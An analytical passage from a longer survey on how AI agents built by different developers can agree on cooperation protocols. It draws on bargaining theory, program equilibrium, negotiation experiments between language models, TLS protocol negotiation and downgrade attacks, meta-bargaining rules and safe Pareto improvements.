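James Morrow (1994), in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation*, found that disputes over dividing the gains make it harder to share information, and that an arrangement can solve either problem but not both. Suppose two developers each have private test results on whether protocol A or protocol B is more reliable. If they agree to adopt whichever protocol the results favour, each has a reason to slant its results toward the protocol it prefers. If they agree to alternate regardless of the results, neither gains by slanting them, but they may use the less reliable protocol half the time.

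In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states usually face both the problem of how to divide the gains and the problem of cheating, so neither should be singled out as the main one. States first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. If they expect no deal to hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Programs that read each other's code can enforce a deal within a single round, so for developers who use them, most of the remaining difficulty may lie in the bargaining.

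Fearon's model has two possible deals, and each side holds out until one concedes. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per year in total. One deal gives side 1 a share of *x* = 0.75, the other gives it *y* = 0.25, and side 2 gets the rest. Until they agree, each side loses *c* = 0.25 per year. Both discount the future at a rate of *r* per year. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

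With these numbers it equals 0.5/*r*, which is 5 years at a discount rate of 10 percent and 25 years at 2 percent. More patient parties hold out longer because they value the long-run benefits of the better deal more and lose less by waiting. At the parties' own discount rate, the delay wastes a third of the value of cooperation in both cases, but anyone else who would benefit has to wait five times as long when the rate is 2 percent.

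The same reasoning applies if the deal has a fixed end date, so developers will bargain harder over a protocol they expect to use for ten years than over one they will review after a year. Short terms are riskier for states because they weaken the threat of future retaliation, which states rely on to prevent cheating. Programs such as FairBot don't need that threat, so developers could use short terms at less risk. The model allows only two deals, so it overstates the difficulty of reaching agreement where compromise is possible. It also has equilibria in which one side concedes immediately.

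### When the developer chooses for the user

The principals receive the payoffs in the two-protocol game, but the developer usually chooses the protocol and may have different interests. Suppose one developer supplies the agents on both sides and charges 10 percent of the value of each deal. It earns 0.5 under A and 0.4 under B, so it prefers A, even though users in player 2's position get half as much before fees under A as under B. A developer that charges a flat subscription has less reason to care about the total and more reason to favour the users most likely to leave. A developer that owns a patent on its protocol could also take part of the gains in licence fees.

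Users who are sometimes player 1 and sometimes player 2 may also benefit from A. Someone who is player 1 in a share *s* of encounters averages 1 + 3*s* from A and 2 from B, so A is better for them if *s* is above one third. But a person who uses an agent only for shopping may always be player 2, and a default that is best for the average user can make that person worse off in every deal.

This gives developers a reason to agree early. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers today know little about who would gain from a given arrangement, which makes their problem closer to pure coordination. Two developers who think their users are equally likely to be in either position both expect 2.5 from A and 2 from B, so they can agree on A. Once they learn which position their users occupy, their interests conflict.

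Protocols also differ in what they cost each side to run. Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, compared 198 messages in plain English with versions in compact notation, using models from six vendors. Vendors bill by the token, a small piece of text, and each divides text into tokens differently. The compact versions took 5.6 percent more tokens than English with Anthropic's model but 9.5 percent fewer with DeepSeek's. The combined cost would hide this difference, so Lee proposes that companies adopt a shared format only if each saves money.

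### Whether users with weaker agents get worse deals

Even without an explicit rule for dividing gains, different language models tend to divide them differently. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from three companies. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and both got nothing without a deal. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. These shares depend partly on the prompts, which were the same for all the models.

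Within a model family, the stronger model did somewhat better. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Across companies, a model's capability was a poor predictor of its share. As sellers against the other companies' best models, Qwen's best model kept a 27 percent share and Google's kept 48 percent. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and none for the best models.

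The patience that the prompts assigned to each side mattered most, accounting for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. Developers can set patience to any level, regardless of how much a delay actually harms the user, so a default setting may affect users more than the choice of model does.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without human help in four parallel markets. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.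 Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and a more competitive market could produce larger gaps.

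In an earlier experiment, weaker models lost more as sellers than as buyers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over the prices of real products such as electronics and cars. Compared with deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, weaker models earned 9.5 percent less on average as sellers and paid about 2 percent more as buyers. These models are now old, but Project Deal shows that the gap between a company's best model and a cheap one remains.

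The effect of users' instructions is less clear. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. By contrast, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote their own prompts, and the results varied more than in negotiations between humans. Differences in users' skill may therefore carry over to their agents.

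Training one side's agent to negotiate can hurt the other side. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) reports on seller agents that learned by trial and error. In the two larger models, under one training setting, the buyer's loss was 88 and 93 percent of the seller's gain, so their combined gain barely changed. With a learning rate three times as high, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain, and the combined gain rose. A developer that trains agents only to benefit its own users may mostly be taking value from other developers' users.

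*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two proposed remedies: a basic negotiating service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would require a reliable measure of bargaining ability. Liang and Xu's results suggest a single score would not work, because the same model can be a strong buyer but a weak seller.

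### Four ways to share the gains

Side payments can remove the disagreement between the welfare functions. If the players can transfer payoffs one for one, they can adopt A, for a total of 5, and player 1 can give 1.5 to player 2. Each then gets 2.5, which is more than either gets under B. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all select this division, and it also satisfies the utilitarian rule, which requires only that the total be as high as possible.

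This requires a form of payment that both sides value equally and a way to make it binding. The payment must also reach the users who lose from A, not just their developer. Its size still depends on fallbacks. If player 1 has a fallback of 1, or convinces player 2 that it does, the same three rules reduce the payment from 1.5 to 1.

Alternating between A and B requires repeated meetings but no money. If the relationship might end, alternating favours the agent whose preferred protocol is used first. For example, if the agents start with A and each meeting has an even chance of being the last, their average payoffs are 3.33 and 1.33, instead of the 3 and 1.5 they would get from using A and B equally often.

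A lottery also works for a single meeting. It requires a random number that neither side can influence or replace after seeing the result. The player who loses the draw has no reason to back out, because even the less favourable protocol is better than the fallback. However, payoffs must reflect how each principal feels about risk. A small company that can't afford a bad result may value an even lottery at much less than the money it would bring on average.

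Bundling works when the players have opposite advantages on different issues. Suppose the developers must also choose a data format, and one format gives payoffs of (1, 4) while the other gives (2, 2). Choosing the option with equal payoffs on each issue gives a total of (4, 4). If player 2 accepts protocol A in exchange for the format it prefers, both get 5, and all four welfare functions favour the bundle.

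To find such a trade, each side must know what the other values and make its concessions conditional on the other's. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models often infer a partner's preferences early and accurately but don't reliably use what they infer to trade concessions. Giving the models a template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective. Developers who want the gains from bundling may have to negotiate the package themselves before they deploy their agents.

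## Building an agent that supports several protocols

Developers who can't settle on one protocol before deployment can build agents that support several. In the two-protocol game, an agent that supports both A and B can agree with a partner that uses only one of them. The simplest approach is to give the agent a list of programs to cooperate with. More ambitious designs have the agent test how its partner would behave, or watch the partner and adjust.

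### Lists of recognized programs

With a small change, CliqueBot can cooperate with any program whose text is on a list. Barasz and colleagues found this patch brittle because the developer must decide in advance which programs to list, and the modified CliqueBot can't evaluate a new partner.

They also warn that the list should contain only programs that would cooperate in return. Suppose player 1 submits a program that cooperates with its own copies and with CliqueBot, and player 2 submits CliqueBot. Player 1's program finds CliqueBot on its list and cooperates. CliqueBot compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects. Player 1 earns 0 and player 2 earns 4, whereas both would have earned 1 if player 1 had left CliqueBot off the list. No program can support CliqueBot alongside another protocol, because supporting the other protocol requires extra text and CliqueBot defects against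 any program whose text differs from its own.

Support therefore has to be mutual, which is awkward when programs list each other's complete texts. Two files can't each contain a full copy of the other, because each would have to be longer than the other. Also, when one developer changes a program, everyone else must update their lists, which changes their own programs' texts and breaks their entries on other lists. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping the lists in a separate file and comparing only the rest of the program, but they must first agree to do this.

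### Accepting any partner that would cooperate

FairBot tests its partner's behaviour, so it can cooperate with programs that its designers never listed. A developer could extend this test to several protocols by having the program check them in turn. Suppose player 1's program looks for a proof that its partner will use A, and uses A if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for B. If both searches fail, it takes the fallback. If player 2's program checks the protocols in the same order, the argument from Löb's theorem applies and both programs use A.

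If player 2's program checks B first, however, both programs end up with the fallback, even though each supports both protocols and can search without limit:

1. Player 2's program uses A only if there is no proof that player 1's program will use B. To prove that player 2's program will use A, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that no such proof exists.
2. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any statement lacks a proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.
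3. Player 1's program therefore never finds a proof that its partner will use A, and never uses A. By the same reasoning, player 2's program never uses B.
4. Player 1's program then looks for a proof that its partner will use B. This is false, so there is no proof. Player 2's second search fails for the same reason, and both earn 0.

The developers can fix this by agreeing on the order in which their programs check the protocols. If both programs use the same public random number to choose which protocol to check first, they always match and earn 3 and 1.5 on average.

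Agents that can't read a partner's code need another way to recognize which protocol it supports. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent may know little more about its partner than the company or model family it comes from. The agent can still decide based on how likely the partner is to support the same protocol. Suppose cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 3 if the partner supports the same protocol and 0 if it doesn't, while defecting earns 1 either way. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a match is above one third.

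### Agents that switch norms

Stastny and colleagues ran the main experiment on how separately trained agents fail to agree and how flexibility helps. They used four environments, two of which have a single cooperative outcome that both players can accept.

| Environment | What the players do | Several competing cooperative outcomes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect in each round | No |
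| Coin Game | Collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 | No |
| Repeated two-protocol game | Choose A or B in each round | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Collect some coins jointly and others alone. Taking only joint coins gives the largest total but favours one player | Yes |

Some agents used amTFT(*w*), a form of tit-for-tat. This algorithm learns one policy that maximizes a welfare function *w* and another that punishes the partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner seems to cheat. Some of these agents used the utilitarian welfare function, and others used one that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Other agents used LOLA, which takes no explicit welfare function and accounts for how the partner is learning.

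The researchers compared self-play, in which agents play partners they trained with, with cross-play, in which they play partners trained separately. An outcome got the top score if it was the best possible under either welfare function, so the score favoured neither standard of fairness.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the other two environments, cross-play scores fell slightly when agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the two-protocol game, agents from separate LOLA runs learned different protocols and then failed to cooperate with each other, although nobody had given them conflicting standards. In the bargaining Coin Game, amTFT(*w*) sometimes punished a partner for cheating when the partner was only following a different standard of fairness.

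To fix this, the researchers built amTFT(*W*), which accepts a set *W* of welfare functions:

1. The agent starts with one function from *W*, chosen at random or by preference.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from *W*.
3. If the partner seems to be cheating, the agent punishes it as before.

The random draw in step 2 keeps two mismatched agents from endlessly switching to each other's protocol at the same time. If both choose A or B with equal probability after each mismatch, they lose one round on average before they match, which is 5 percent of a 20-round game. If each chooses its own favourite with 90 percent probability, they match only 18 percent of the time and lose about 4.6 rounds on average.

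In the two-protocol game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of welfare functions did not overlap. The results for the bargaining Coin Game were less clear-cut. The table shows the scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| | Player 2 accepts only utilitarian | Player 2 accepts only inequality-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 accepts only utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
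| Player 1 accepts only inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Of the two pairs with nothing in common, one scored 0.12 and the other 0.92. This is probably because the two standards conflict only when the player who gains less from the joint coins demands compensation and the other refuses. If that player asks for nothing and the other would have allowed compensation, neither sees anything to punish. Flexibility on either side raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91.

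The experiment used small networks and two hand-picked welfare functions, and the agents knew each other's rewards exactly. Real agents would find it harder to distinguish cheating from a different idea of fairness, especially if a cheating agent can pretend to have one.

### Which protocol to try first

An agent that supports several protocols must open with one of them, possibly without knowing which ones its partner supports. *Modeling two-language competition dynamics* (2012) describes Iriberri and Uriarte's model of this problem for languages. Everyone speaks the majority language, and some people also speak a minority language that they prefer, but nobody can tell in advance who does. Two bilingual people get *m* each if they use the minority language and *n* each if they use the majority one. Someone who opens in the minority language and then has to switch gets *n* − *c*.

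If a share α of people are bilingual, a bilingual person does better by opening in the minority language when *c* is less than (*m* − *n*)α/(1 − α). With *m* = 3, *n* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, this requires more than a third of people to be bilingual. Below that share, two bilingual people who meet will use the language they both like less. Similarly, a better protocol could go unused even between two agents that support it.

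Agents that meet repeatedly can learn what a partner supports by trying. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, trained agents to do this in three stages:

1. They trained agents in self-play, each of which learned one fixed convention, and sorted them into groups by how well they scored with one another.
2. They trained adaptive agents, each with partners from only some of the groups, so that each could follow several conventions but not all.
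3. They trained the final agent with partners of both kinds. It had to find out whether a partner could switch to a better convention or whether it had to follow the partner's.

The final agent learned to test whether a partner would change conventions. When its partner in a simple matching game was fixed on the worst convention, the agent tried to move it to a better one for 3 to 6 rounds before giving in, while most other methods gave in after 1 to 3 rounds.

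The researchers also tested it on a task of meeting at one of six landmarks and on a simulated manufacturing task. They report that when some conventions were worth more than others, it gained 10 to 50 percent with adaptive partners and lost 0 to 5 percent with fixed ones. The table shows reward as a percentage of the most each partner could have achieved, in the versions where every convention had a different value.

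| Task and partners | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching game, fixed partners | 86 | 95 |
| Matching game, adaptive partners | 81 | 64 |
| Meeting at a landmark, fixed partners | 97 | 88 |
| Meeting at a landmark, adaptive partners | 91 | 75 |
| Manufacturing, fixed partners | 63 | 61 |
| Manufacturing, adaptive partners | 67 | 18 |

On this measure, probing lowered performance by 9 points with fixed partners in the matching game, a larger drop than the 0 to 5 percent figure suggests. The largest gain was in manufacturing, where agents trained by other methods often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit. Two agents designed to follow can therefore fail to coordinate, as can two that never yield.

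The mix of training partners also matters. Self-play tends to find some conventions much more often than others, so an agent trained with the resulting partners gets little practice with the rarer ones. In a separate test, weighting every convention equally in training raised the agent's reward by up to 40 percent when it was then paired with partners spread evenly across conventions.

All these tasks gave both players the same reward, so they involved coordination without bargaining. If the players preferred different conventions, an agent trained to steer its partner might steer towards the one it preferred, and two such agents could waste many rounds, each trying to steer the other towards its own convention.

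### How browsers and servers agree on encryption

Agents that can exchange messages don't need to discover each other's protocols by trial and error. Web browsers and servers already solve this problem with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts their communication. It supports many encryption methods, and different organizations build the two sides. The negotiation in the current version, as specified by Rescorla, in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, works roughly as follows:

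1. The browser sends a list of the methods it supports, in order of preference.
2. The server ignores any method it doesn't recognize, chooses one of the others and names it in its reply.
3. If the two sides have no method in common, the server must end the connection. If the server names a method that the browser didn't offer, the browser must end it.
4. Each side sends a check value calculated from all the negotiation messages, so that the other can tell if anyone has altered them.

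Step 2 lets developers add new methods without breaking connections to older servers, but only if servers follow the rule. Many older servers rejected any browser that announced a newer version of TLS than their own, so the designers of TLS 1.3 had to move the real version list to a new field and leave the previous version's number in the old one. Developers of cooperation protocols could avoid this problem by testing from the start that their agents ignore unknown entries.

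### Downgrade attacks

Supporting several methods also exposes an agent to downgrade attacks, in which someone who controls the connection makes the two sides use a weaker method than they would have chosen. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) analyses fifteen such attacks on TLS and related systems, some of them theoretical, and classifies thirteen as breaking security outright.

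The Logjam attack shows how this works. Some servers still supported weak "export-grade" encryption for the sake of old browsers.

1. The browser offers only strong methods. The attacker intercepts the list and replaces it with one that contains only an export-grade method.
2. The server chooses that method and sends weak key material.
3. The attacker changes the method's name in the reply back to a strong one. The server's signature covers the key material but not the name, so the browser accepts both.
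4. The attacker works out the secret keys quickly enough to forge the check values at the end of the negotiation, then reads the traffic.

The browser in this example didn't support the weak method at all. The server's support for it was enough.

Other attacks exploited what happens after a failure. Some browsers responded to a failed connection by retrying with an older version of TLS, and the POODLE attack triggered this by blocking the first attempts. Many mail servers sent messages unencrypted if they couldn't set up encryption, and one study found signs that someone had corrupted the request for encryption on more than 41,000 mail servers.

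TLS 1.3 removed the weak methods, and its specification recommends against retrying with older versions. A server that supports version 1.3 but selects an older one must put a fixed marker in its reply. If a browser that supports 1.3 receives this marker, somebody has interfered, and the browser must end the connection.

Cooperation protocols could face similar attacks, for example from a competitor who gains when two other companies' agents fail to agree. Three of the defences apply directly. Agents should confirm both the protocol lists they exchanged and the final choice. They should not fall back to a less safe protocol when negotiation fails. And they should not keep an exploitable protocol, such as unconditional cooperation, just to stay compatible with older partners.

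Retiring old protocols also saves money. In *Costly bilingualism model in a population with one zealot* (2013), a bilingual person gets the payoff of whichever language the other person speaks, minus a fixed cost. Under the same rule in the two-protocol game, if half of player 1's partners use only A and half use only B, supporting only A earns 2 on average and supporting both earns 3 minus the cost. Supporting both is therefore worthwhile at any cost below 1. If 80 percent of partners use only A, the limit falls to 0.4. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) describes a similar model in which one technology is better than the other. In that model, populations with many users of a compatible interface tend to adopt that interface more widely first and then switch to the better technology.

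### Partners that claim to support only their favourite

The check values in TLS reveal tampering by a third party, but not a partner that leaves a method it supports off its own list. This matters less for encryption, where both sides normally want a strong method, than in the two-protocol game, where they want different protocols. If agents copied the TLS rule that one side offers a list and the other chooses from it, the chooser would pick its favourite. Using a public random number to choose among the protocols that both support would be fairer.

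Even then, each side can gain by hiding a protocol. The table shows the average payoffs if an even lottery chooses between A and B whenever both sides list both.

| | Player 2 lists only A | Player 2 lists only B | Player 2 lists both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 lists only A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 lists only B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 lists both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

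If both players list both protocols, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by listing only A, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by listing only B. If both do this, they share no protocol and get nothing. In one equilibrium, each player lists only its favourite protocol a third of the time and both protocols otherwise. They fail to coordinate one time in nine, and their average payoffs are about 2.67 and 1.33. These are twice the payoffs in the randomized equilibrium where each agent supported only one protocol, so supporting both is valuable even if agents sometimes hide that they do.

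Reading the partner's code can expose an agent that supports B and denies it, but it doesn't help against a developer who has removed B to get A. One remedy is for an agent to accept a one-protocol partner's terms only some of the time. If player 2's agent accepts A with a probability of 70 percent when player 1 lists only A, player 1 earns 2.8 on average, less than the 3 it would get by listing both. Any probability below 75 percent makes listing both better for player 1, and the same limit applies when player 2 lists only B. The rule works only if player 1's developer knows about it in advance. If player 1 has a good reason for supporting only A, the rule also lowers player 2's average earnings from 1 to 0.7.

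Without such a rule, a flexible agent ends up accepting an inflexible agent's terms. Accepting more welfare functions can also leave an agent worse off when its partner is flexible. In the table, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3 if it adds B when player 2 lists both. Stastny and colleagues write that replacing one accepted welfare function with a set that includes it leaves nobody worse off, but this holds only against a partner that insists on a single norm.

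They also show that no design avoids this trade-off entirely. Suppose player 1's strategy is part of an equilibrium that leads to A, and player 2's is part of one that leads to B. Player 1 then can't get more than 2, because otherwise player 1 would have gained by deviating from the B equilibrium. Likewise, player 2 can't get more than 1. An agent that reaches an efficient outcome with both kinds of partner must therefore use a strategy that is not in equilibrium, which a partner can exploit.

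## Bargaining over which protocol to use

Two agents that support both protocols A and B still have to choose between them. They could draw lots, alternate, or apply a rule such as the Nash bargaining solution. A procedure for choosing a cooperation protocol is a meta-protocol. It divides the gains just as a protocol does, so developers may disagree about it too.

Suppose player 1's agent always picks the protocol with the larger total, which is A, and player 2's agent follows a public lottery that picks A or B with equal probability. They match only when the lottery picks A, so their average payoffs are 2 and 0.5. Their developers could add a third procedure for choosing between these two, but they might disagree about that one too. This regress stops only at a level where they already agree or don't care.

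### Bargaining over bargaining solutions

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s as meta-bargaining. According to Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, Eric van Damme was the first to model bargainers with different standards of fairness. In van Damme's procedure, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each player names a rule for dividing the gains. If both players can have what their own rules assign them, they get it. Otherwise, the procedure discards every outcome that gives a player more than their own rule assigned them, and applies both rules again to the remaining outcomes.

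For example, if the one-sided protocol C, with payoffs of (5, 0), is added to the two-protocol game, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (3.33, 1.33) and the Nash rule selects (3, 1.5). Player 1 proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and player 2 proposes the Nash rule, because each gets more under the rule it proposes.

1. Player 1 asks for 3.33 and player 2 asks for 1.5. These demands are incompatible, because player 1 can get at most 3 if player 2 gets 1.5.
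2. The procedure discards outcomes that give player 1 more than 3.33 or player 2 more than 1.5. Player 1's maximum has fallen from 5 to 3.33, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now assigns player 1 only 3.16. The Nash rule still selects (3, 1.5).
3. Player 1's next demands are 3.08 and 3.04. They keep approaching 3, and the players end up at (3, 1.5).

Player 1 gained nothing by naming the more favourable rule. Van Damme proved that the Nash rule is the only one that is in equilibrium with itself in every bargaining game. The proof covers rules that are efficient, treat the players alike, don't depend on units, and never make a player worse off when the partner becomes more averse to risk. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules depend on units, so the proof doesn't apply to developers who favour them. In *A Universal Meta Bargaining Realization of the Nash Solution*, Trockel reached the same result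 with a procedure that allows every rule and any number of players.

These procedures would settle the matter if everyone accepted one of them, but other procedures favour other rules. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) discusses a variant by Youngsub Chun in which only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is in equilibrium. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) changes Chun's variant so that only the egalitarian rule is in equilibrium. Under the procedure in *The Averaging Mechanism* (1997), each player does best to name the rule that gives them everything. The result is the discrete Raiffa solution, which averages the two extreme proposals, treats the average as the new fallback, and repeats. The table shows what each procedure would give in the game with protocol C.

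| Procedure | Rule that prevails | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Van Damme's | Nash | 3, 1.5 |
| Chun's variant | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.33, 1.33 |
| Averaging mechanism | Discrete Raiffa | 3.25, 1.38 |
| Changed version of Chun's variant | Egalitarian | 2, 2 |

Player 1's payoff ranges from 2 to 4 depending on whether the players choose A or B, and from 2 to 3.33 depending on which procedure they use to choose. Bargaining over the procedure instead of the protocol therefore removes only a third of the disagreement.

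The procedures also have flaws. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's procedure can waste part of the gains. In the example, if player 1 names the Nash rule and player 2 names Kalai–Smorodinsky, player 1 asks for 3, player 2 asks for 1.33, and both get what they ask for. Player 2 could have had 1.5 without reducing player 1's payoff.

*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) measures how far apart the main bargaining rules are. It finds that the Nash, Raiffa and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lie close together, while the utilitarian solution is a problematic case. Developers who limited themselves to the first three would have little to argue about. But without a procedure for reconciling demands, a small gap does as much harm as a large one. Demands of 3.33 and 1.5 are only slightly too high, yet both players would get nothing.

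### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the disagreement unresolved but makes it less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who each send a representative to play for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to all players' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the original instructions would have played out. Suppose two countries' representatives might go to war over a territory. The countries could instruct them to replace any war with a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The countries don't have to predict whether war would have broken out or agree on who deserves the territory.

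*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a worked example based on Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Player 2 also has a third action, conceding, which gives payoffs of (8, 0) whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never choose it, since swerving always pays more. But the total of 8 is higher than any other, so the players can use it if they can bind themselves to share the proceeds. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and to act on the result as follows:

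- If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 3, for payoffs of (5, 3).
- In the opposite case the payment is 5, for (3, 5).
- If both write "swerve", it is 4, for (4, 4).
- If both write "dare", a lottery makes both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, for (−2, −2) on average.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic problem on a different scale. Each should expect the same behavior from the other as in the original game, and no outcome is worse for either player. This matters because the players may not share a prediction of how the original game would go. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will accept a coin toss between those two outcomes, but both can accept the paper game.

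The method doesn't determine which safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to use. A different agreement could add 2 to player 1's payoff in every outcome and leave player 2's unchanged, and a third could do the reverse. Both are SPIs. If each player insists on the one that favours them, they are back in the original game with its risk of −9. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this instance of the regress the SPI selection problem.

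### Renegotiation in the Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a partial solution for programs that can read each other. Its example is the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet.

| What the assistants choose | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
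| Both choose Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

The two programs can still clash even though they can read each other's code. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 will probably submit the program "choose Slot 1 if the other program always chooses Slot 1; otherwise choose Slot 2". This program is sensible because it gets player 2's preferred slot when the other program is willing to give way, and avoids a mismatch when it isn't. Player 1's best reply is "always Slot 1", which earns 3. Submitting "always Slot 2" would earn 1 whether player 2 is flexible or not, so "always Slot 1" is better whenever the chance that player 2 is flexible exceeds one third. Player 2 can reason the same way about player 1, in which case both insist on their preferred slots and get 0. This outcome is still a subjective equilibrium,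 the solution concept in the paper, because that only requires each player to make the best choice given their beliefs.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program a player would otherwise have submitted, which becomes its default:

1. It checks whether the partner's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the program runs its default.
2. If it is, the program works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
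3. It applies its renegotiation function, which replaces a bad outcome with one that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the partner's function gives the same replacement, both programs carry it out. Otherwise they act as their defaults would have done.

If both functions replace a mismatch with Slot 3, two insistent players get 1 each instead of 0. Adding this stage doesn't leave a player worse off as long as partners don't treat renegotiation programs worse than their defaults. The result improves if the functions agree and otherwise stays the same. But player 1 could choose a function that replaces every mismatch with Slot 1 while player 2 chooses one that replaces it with Slot 2, and they would again get 0.

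### Announcing sets of acceptable outcomes

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the mismatch. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule shared by both programs, called a selection function, picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players can also use lotteries over the slots to reach payoffs between those in the table.

Player 1 can now try for Slot 1 and may still reach an agreement if player 2 refuses it. Its set could contain (3, 1) and every outcome that is no better than this for either player. If player 2 accepts (3, 1), player 1 gets 3. If player 2 accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, the sets may still overlap at (1, 1).

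If a program accepts the same set of outcomes from every partner, adding an outcome to that set can lower its payoff. Suppose player 1's set contains a lottery worth (1.5, 0.6) but not (1, 1), and player 2 would accept either. They settle on the lottery. If player 1 adds (1, 1) to reach agreement with tougher partners, the selection function may pick it here too, and player 1 loses 0.5. Each program's set therefore has to depend on the partner's program, so that player 1 can accept (1, 1) only from partners who would otherwise leave it with less.

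The paper argues that players have no stake in which selection function they share, even if one function favours player 1 whenever it has a choice. Two programs that reach an outcome under one function can reach it under any other by shrinking their sets to that single outcome. Players should therefore expect the same results from every function and have no reason to reject the one their partner proposes. Choosing the function is a pure coordination problem, much like choosing a programming language.

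This argument is convincing for players who will adjust their sets once they know the function. It is weaker for a developer whose sets are already fixed, because a function that favours player 1 would then leave player 2 worse off. Even if the players don't care which function they use, they still have to coordinate on one, because two programs with different selection functions may pick different outcomes from the same overlap.

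### Why both sides concede this much and no more

The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player is always willing to use a program that secures at least the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes run from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). Each player therefore does at least as well as if they had given in completely to the other side's demand.

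The reasoning for player 1, starting from a mismatch, is as follows:

1. Player 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These run from (1, 1) to (3, 1).
2. All of them are better for player 1 than the mismatch, so accepting them does no direct harm.
3. They also give player 2 no reason to bargain harder. Player 2 gets 1 in each of them, the same as in player 1's favourite outcome, so refusing (3, 1) in the hope of a better offer would gain player 2 nothing.
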